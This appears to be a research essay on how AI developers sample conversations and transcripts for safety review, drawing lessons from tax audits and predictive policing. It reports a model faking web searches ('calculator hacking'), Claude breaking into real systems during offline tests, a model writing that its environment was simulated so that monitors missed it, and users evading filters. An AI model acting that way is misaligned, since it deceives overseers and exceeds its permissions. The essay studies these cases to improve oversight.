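The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of scenario. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly and checked whether Bloom could tell them from normal models. For one quirk, the scores of the quirky and normal models differed by about six points with most auditors, but by only one point when GPT-5 was the auditor. A test that finds no misbehavior may only mean that the auditor was bad at provoking it.

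### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach is to draw tests from users' conversations instead of choosing regions. OpenAI introduced this method in December 2025. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported a larger study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. A judge checked each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers used the resulting rates to forecast the new model's behavior after release.

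OpenAI also tests models on difficult prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Tests on the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases. Tests on the difficult prompts did so in seven, about as many as guessing would.

The forecasts did less well when compared with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average, largely because many rates had barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between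 the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

Real conversations also look less like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it labeled 99% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of genuine conversations.

Outsiders can use public chat data instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) repeated the method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, but were far less accurate for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in those older chats.

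As with software faults, a random sample will miss most very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so developers would still need targeted red-teaming.

### Why the failures found don't show how common failures are

A good search finds more failures than a random sample would, so its yield overstates how common they are. In the opening example, the 90/10 split toward the right half finds an average of 1.8 failures in 100 tests, though only 1% of inputs fail. The tester can correct this by weighting each half by its size:

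0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0% = 1%

Williams and colleagues suggest a correction of this sort, similar to importance sampling, for rare failures. It works only if tests are chosen at random within each region and every region gets some. It can't be applied to results from an auditor that keeps changing its approach until the model misbehaves, because nobody knows how often real users would produce the same conversation.

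The choice of scenarios has a similar effect. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the number of seeds that could bring out a given behavior, and that number is largely arbitrary. Doubling the number of scenarios about flattery would raise the average flattery score without any change in the model. Jia and colleagues found that 47.1% of runs were unsafe, but that rate likewise applies to their scenarios, not to agents in daily use.

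Search results can still be useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in ordinary WildChat conversations, and their ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. They are unsure whether the rankings agree because everyday behavior predicts behavior in high-stakes scenarios or because ordinary failures account for much of Petri's overall score.

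### When to stop

A red team that keeps testing will eventually find a failure in almost any model, so finding one means little unless the team also reports how many attempts it took. Even then, if the team stopped at its first failure, dividing one by the number of tests overestimates the failure rate on average. If 1% of random tests fail, rates calculated this way will average 4.7%, because an early failure produces a very high rate, up to 100% if the first test fails.

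The team should set its budget and define a pass before it begins. By the 3/n rule, 100 random tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. That limit doesn't hold for targeted tests. If the team ran only ten of its 100 tests in one half of the inputs, that half could still have a failure rate of more than 25%, which would make the overall rate about 13% even if the other half never failed.

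After developers fix a fault, testers have to restart the count with new tests. Hamlet and Taylor point out that the tests that exposed the fault have no special value once it is fixed, so passing them gives little reason for confidence.

An exploratory search needs a different rule because its purpose is to discover new kinds of failure. One option is to use an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If testers keep sampling in the same way, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures found. For example, if testers have found 40 failures and six kinds have appeared only once, the next failure has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. When this chance falls to a level chosen in advance, testers can move their remaining tests to another region.

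## Choosing which AI conversations to review: lessons from tax audits

A red team can stop once it has found a failure, but a company that reviews real conversations usually wants to catch as many incidents as possible and to estimate the total number from what its reviewers find. Tax authorities have the same two aims, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pursues them with two kinds of audit.

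### Targeted and random audits

The IRS uses operational audits to recover money. A statistical model scores tax returns, the IRS is more likely to audit those with high scores, and examiners look mainly at the suspicious items. To measure evasion, the IRS also runs research audits, for which it draws returns at random from groups with similar incomes and tax credits, and examiners check almost every line. The results help it estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, or 15% of the taxes owed, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

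The IRS also trains its scoring model on the research audits. If it trained it on operational audits instead, the model would learn only about the kinds of returns that earlier versions had picked for audit.

Random audits are easy to cut because they recover less money than targeted audits and fall mostly on honest people. The research sample shrank from 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 13,000 a year by the early 2010s and 4,000 in 2021. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The sample once included more than 2,500 returns a year claiming a tax credit for low-income workers and now includes fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

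Even in a random sample, examiners count only the evasion they recognize. The IRS adjusts for what they miss, and GAO reports that this raises the estimate of individuals' underreporting by about 92%. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners reviewed the same returns and generally identified different problems.

An AI company can check its reviewers in a similar way by having two people read the same conversations independently. If each finds 20 incidents and 10 of those are the same, each reader seems to catch about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 40. That estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both readers to spot.

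### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* whether a single set of audits could both recover money and measure evasion. They worked with the IRS and used its research audits from 2006 to 2014, so they already knew how much extra tax was owed on each return. Each year, a computer program could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information on each. It received the results a year late, as the IRS usually does.

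Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. Train a model on past audits to predict how much extra tax each return owes.
2. Convert the predictions to scores. An adjustable setting determines how strongly the scores favor the riskiest returns.
3. Group returns with similar scores into bins.
4. Pick a bin with probability proportional to its average score, then pick a return from it at random. Repeat until the audits run out.
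5. Weight each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

Suppose a low-risk bin has 6,000 returns and gets 60 audits, while a high-risk bin has 1,000 returns and gets 360. A return in the low-risk bin has a 1% chance of selection, so each audited return there represents 100 returns. A return in the high-risk bin has a 36% chance, so each audited one represents about 2.8. The estimated total is

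T̂ = Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where yᵢ is the extra tax found on audited return i and pᵢ is its chance of selection. Return i adds yᵢ/pᵢ to the total with probability pᵢ, so on average it adds exactly yᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased however strongly the audits favor risky returns, as long as every return has some chance of selection. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it uses the same principle as the weights in importance sampling.

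The table shows the results over the nine years. Bias is the average error in the estimate of evasion, and spread is the standard deviation of the error over 20 repetitions with different subsets of the data.

| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
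| Highest predictions and some random audits, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same audits, with an estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favoring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favoring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its revenue was statistically indistinguishable from that of the method that took only the highest predictions. But its estimates were less precise, varying 1.7 times as much as those from random audits even at the more precise setting.

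A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for the model's estimate in the third row, 15% for random audits and 25% for the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. The model does well partly because it reuses data from earlier years. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. An AI company has another reason to be cautious, because a model trained on last month's incidents may be badly wrong after an update changes how the AI behaves.

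Henderson and colleagues also tried prioritizing returns with uncertain predictions, hoping to learn more from them. This led to more audits of high earners but no more revenue, apparently because predictions for high incomes are noisy. Reviewers who focus on the conversations a judge finds hardest to classify could have the same problem if many of those are ambiguous even to people.

The experiment posed an easier problem than reviewing AI conversations does. The program audited about one return in 20 each year, whereas people at Anthropic read about one transcript in a million. The taxpayers also could not change their behavior in response to the audits.

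The IRS now splits its research audits between the two aims. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random across the population and chose another 2,500 based on how much an audit would likely change the tax owed. It stopped using its old sampling method after 2019, before it had evaluated the new one.

### A thousand reviews for a million conversations

Suppose an AI company has a million conversations and enough staff to read 1,000 of them. A simple filter flags 100,000 conversations. The incident rate is 1% among those and 0.01% among the other 900,000, so there are 1,000 incidents in the flagged group and 90 outside it.

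If the aim is to catch incidents, all the reviews should go to the flagged group, where they will find about ten. Reading 1,000 conversations at random would find about one. But if the aim is to estimate the total, reviewers have to read some of the other conversations too. The most precise split, Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of reviews proportional to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p its incident rate. The square root is the standard deviation within the group, so larger and more varied groups get more reviews. Here the formula gives about 9,950 for the flagged group and 9,000 for the rest, a split of roughly 52/48.

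| Reviews of flagged and other conversations | Incidents found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 and 900 (random) | 1.1 | 1,040 |
| 525 and 475 (Neyman) | 5.3 | 600 |
| 800 and 200 | 8.0 | 730 |
| 1,000 and 0 | 10 | no estimate for the other group |

An 800/200 split finds 50% more incidents than the Neyman split, and its estimate is only about a fifth less precise. Both estimates are imprecise relative to the true total of 1,090. The Neyman formula also requires the rates the reviews are supposed to measure, so a company would have to start with a guess and adjust the split as results came in.

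With the 800/200 split, each flagged conversation that reviewers read represents 125 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 4,500. Reviewers will usually find about eight incidents in the flagged group and none in the other, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 incidents. But there is a 2% chance that they will find one in the unflagged group, which would raise the estimate to about 5,500. As with importance sampling, the estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one week.

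The same weights apply when a company monitors some kinds of traffic more closely than others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that report, says Anthropic's monitors sampled between 0.02% and 100% of internal traffic, depending on the type. Each alert represents one case in fully monitored traffic but 500 in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

### Accounting for severity

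The IRS ranks returns by dollars, so its targeting already reflects how serious each case is. An AI company has to assign its own severity weights. It can then calculate how much harm to expect one review to catch by multiplying the incident rate by the average harm per incident.

Suppose incidents outside the flagged group do ten times as much harm as those inside it. Reviewing a flagged conversation still catches ten times as much harm, on average, as reviewing an unflagged one, because incidents are 100 times as common in the flagged group. Reviewers therefore catch the most harm by reading only flagged conversations, unless incidents outside the group are more than 100 times as harmful as those inside it.

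When the goal is to measure total harm, the standard deviation of harm outside the flagged group is now ten times as large, so Neyman allocation gives the unflagged conversations about 900 of the 1,000 reviews. A few severe incidents among these 900,000 conversations could account for almost half the harm, and a small sample could easily miss them.

### How little a clean sample rules out

Suppose a company reviews 200 conversations outside the flagged group and finds no incidents. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 13,500 incidents among the 900,000 conversations, compared with only 1,000 in the flagged group. The sample is therefore too small to show that the filter works or that the company can stop reviewing unflagged conversations.

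Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or 900 incidents, takes about 3,000 reviews with no incidents found. A company could reach that number in 15 weeks by reading 200 random conversations a week, if the rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic found in 2026 that searching only where it expected incidents could miss some. It was looking for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found no further incidents as severe as the first four.

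A second case shows how hard it is to check a model's work when incidents are very rare. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for contractors who tested and rated its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 later screened the contractors' 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

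The model had flagged all 92 of those transcripts, so reading them could reveal false alarms but not harmful exchanges it had missed. A random sample of the other exchanges would not have helped much. If reviewers had read 3,000 of them and found no harm, the true rate could still have been 0.1%, or 133,000 harmful exchanges. For events this rare, reviewers can learn more by hiding known examples in the data and counting how many the model finds.

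### When reviewers find what they look for

If reviewers choose conversations based on past findings, an early imbalance can sustain itself. Suppose two topics both have a 2% incident rate, but reviewers happen to read 700 conversations on the first and 300 on the second. They find 14 incidents in the first and 6 in the second. If they divide the next 1,000 reviews in proportion to those counts, they will again read 700 and 300, and the new findings will seem to confirm that the first topic is worse.

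Research on predictive policing has examined this problem. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with survey-based estimates of drug use. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the program would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) report in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that when Lum and Isaac fed the crimes police would discover back into the program, it repeatedly sent officers to the same neighborhoods.

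This was a simulation using a published version of the algorithm, not a study of how police had used it. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company responded that it avoids predicting drug crimes because police may enforce drug laws more strictly in some areas than in others. That is a fair objection to using the study as evidence about the product, but the company also concedes that data from selective enforcement are a poor basis for predictions.

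Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of colored balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime in area A or area B. Every day, the police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, then put it back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same color. Even if both areas have the same crime rate, visits may not split evenly in the long run, because the split depends on the starting records and on luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the police will eventually make almost all their visits to the area with 11%, although its proportionate share would be 52%.

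The loop can be very slow. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, the second area's share of visits will be only about 61% after roughly 26,000 recorded crimes, and reaching 90% would take more than a trillion. The loop is much faster when the rates differ more or the program gradually discards old records. In a simulation that discarded old records, based on two Oakland areas, all visits ended up going to the area that should have received 57% of them.

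The remedy is to correct for how often the police visited each area. If police go to an area 90% of the time, Ensign and colleagues discard 90% of the crimes police discover there, which on average has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting. In their simulations, the shares then approached their true values. For the two topics above, dividing each topic's count by the number of its conversations that were read gives 2% for both.

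Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it, even though Ensign and colleagues assumed that people report crime equally well everywhere. Complaints about AI are probably less reliable than those crime reports, since users tend to like being flattered and may not complain about it. Weighting can't help with a topic that reviewers never read, so every topic needs at least a small chance of review.

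### When people learn where the checks fall

Most misbehavior by AI systems is not a response to the reviewers' plans, but a person who wants to misuse a model may try to work out which conversations get reviewed. A simple inspection game shows what it takes to deter someone like this. Suppose that a violation brings a gain g if nobody inspects it and a penalty f if somebody does. If the probability of inspection is p, the violator expects

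(1 − p) × g − p × f

This is zero or less, and the violation does not pay, when

p ≥ g/(g + f)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, inspecting 10% of cases is enough to deter people. With the 800/200 split, a flagged conversation has a 0.8% chance of review, so the penalty must be at least 124 times the gain. For the other conversations, it must be at least 4,499 times the gain. Someone who faces a penalty 1,000 times the gain will therefore avoid making a harmful request that would be flagged, but has a reason to disguise one so that the filter misses it.

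If people learn to do this, the incident rate in the flagged group will fall while the rate elsewhere rises. A team that looks only at flagged conversations would see the fall as success. A large enough random sample of the other conversations could reveal the shift, and because the selection is unpredictable, nobody can be sure of avoiding review.

The tax data provide some evidence that people adjust their reporting to where the checks are. IRS researchers used random audits to measure misreporting. They expected enforcement to affect compliance more on the lines of a tax return that audits target than on lines a computer already checks, and their findings largely confirmed this. Targeted audits can therefore be worth more than the money they recover directly, because they can also influence how people report. Henderson and colleagues left this effect out.

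In the game, the violator understands the risk and cares about the penalty. A chatbot that flatters someone is not making such a calculation. An agent that tries to get around a monitor is more like this violator. But a company can't assume that a threatened penalty will deter the agent as it might deter a person, so blocking the action is safer.

### When a model reads nearly everything

AI companies no longer have to limit their first check to a small sample. OpenAI monitors almost all of its internal coding agents' work, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. But people still have to deal with the alerts, so false alarms become the main limit.

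Suppose a judge reads all one million conversations in the example, catches 90% of the 1,090 incidents, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. It flags 10,970 conversations, of which only about 981, or 9%, are real incidents. Human reviewers who check 1,000 of the flagged conversations will find about 89 incidents, compared with ten when the company used the simple filter.

| Judge | Share of flags that are correct | Incidents found in 1,000 human reviews |
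|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9% | 89 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10% | 97 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 50% | 495 |

Reducing false alarms helps the reviewers far more than catching the last few incidents, but it doesn't help find the 109 incidents that the judge missed. These are spread among about 989,000 conversations, so 200 random reviews would have only a 2% chance of finding one.

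Some alerts are correct about the user but are not evidence that the model misbehaved. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to refuse. These alerts may help find dangerous users, but a company should not count them when measuring the model's misbehavior. The paper warns against assuming that these monitors are ready to control real traffic.

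Adding layers of automated review can reduce how many transcripts people have to read. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's staff read about 50 transcripts a week, which are those left after a second automated stage filters out false alarms. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested a different kind of layering, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection, and the gain was larger with the stronger of two monitoring models. OpenAI lets its monitor pause a long-running agent and asks the user whether the alarm was false, which spreads the work of checking alarms across many users. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

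Each layer of review can also miss real cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the summaries and human review that follow its monitors. They propose hiding known flaws, such as a code change with a secret backdoor, among agents' ordinary work and measuring how many get past every layer. US airports test security staff similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray screens. If reviewers catch all 30 hidden flaws, they could still be missing up to 10% of flaws of that kind, and the test doesn't measure how well they catch kinds that nobody thought to plant.

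A second model can help find missed incidents, but it may miss the same ones as the first. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the security incidents described above, the monitors that read the monitored model's written reasoning missed the most worrying incident. The model had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behavior reliably.

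A judge with a list of known misbehaviors is of limited use for finding problems that nobody has defined. The tool in *Hodoscope* needs no such list, and the paper mainly measures its success by how many actions a person has to read before finding a confirmed problem. This is a sensible way to compare review tools when human time is the limit, but a tool can score well by finding one obvious problem quickly and missing many others.

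Reviewers also need spare capacity for emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if one incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could read only 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take about two years, although a company would presumably add staff. Detection alone does not stop an agent. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

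### Limits set by privacy

Random review is also intrusive. In the example, people would read more than 900 harmless conversations per incident found. That falls to about 99 if they read only the flagged tenth, and to about ten with the first judge in the table. Similarly, in the tax experiment, 53% of random audits found almost nothing, compared with 37% to 38% of targeted ones. A company can limit the intrusion by having a model read the conversations first, but a random sample that people check will always consist mostly of innocent users.

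Privacy rules can also prevent reviewers from seeing some conversations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers have asked it to keep nothing. The company argues that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together, because each request looks harmless by itself. It reports catching several real attacks this way, including some in which an intruder took over a customer's account and used it against that customer.

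If a company keeps no record of some customers' conversations, those conversations have no chance of being reviewed later, and weighting the reviewed ones can't correct for the gap. Any estimate of the incident rate then covers only the other customers. Live monitors can still check individual requests, but people planning an attack that takes many steps would have a reason to choose an account whose records aren't kept.
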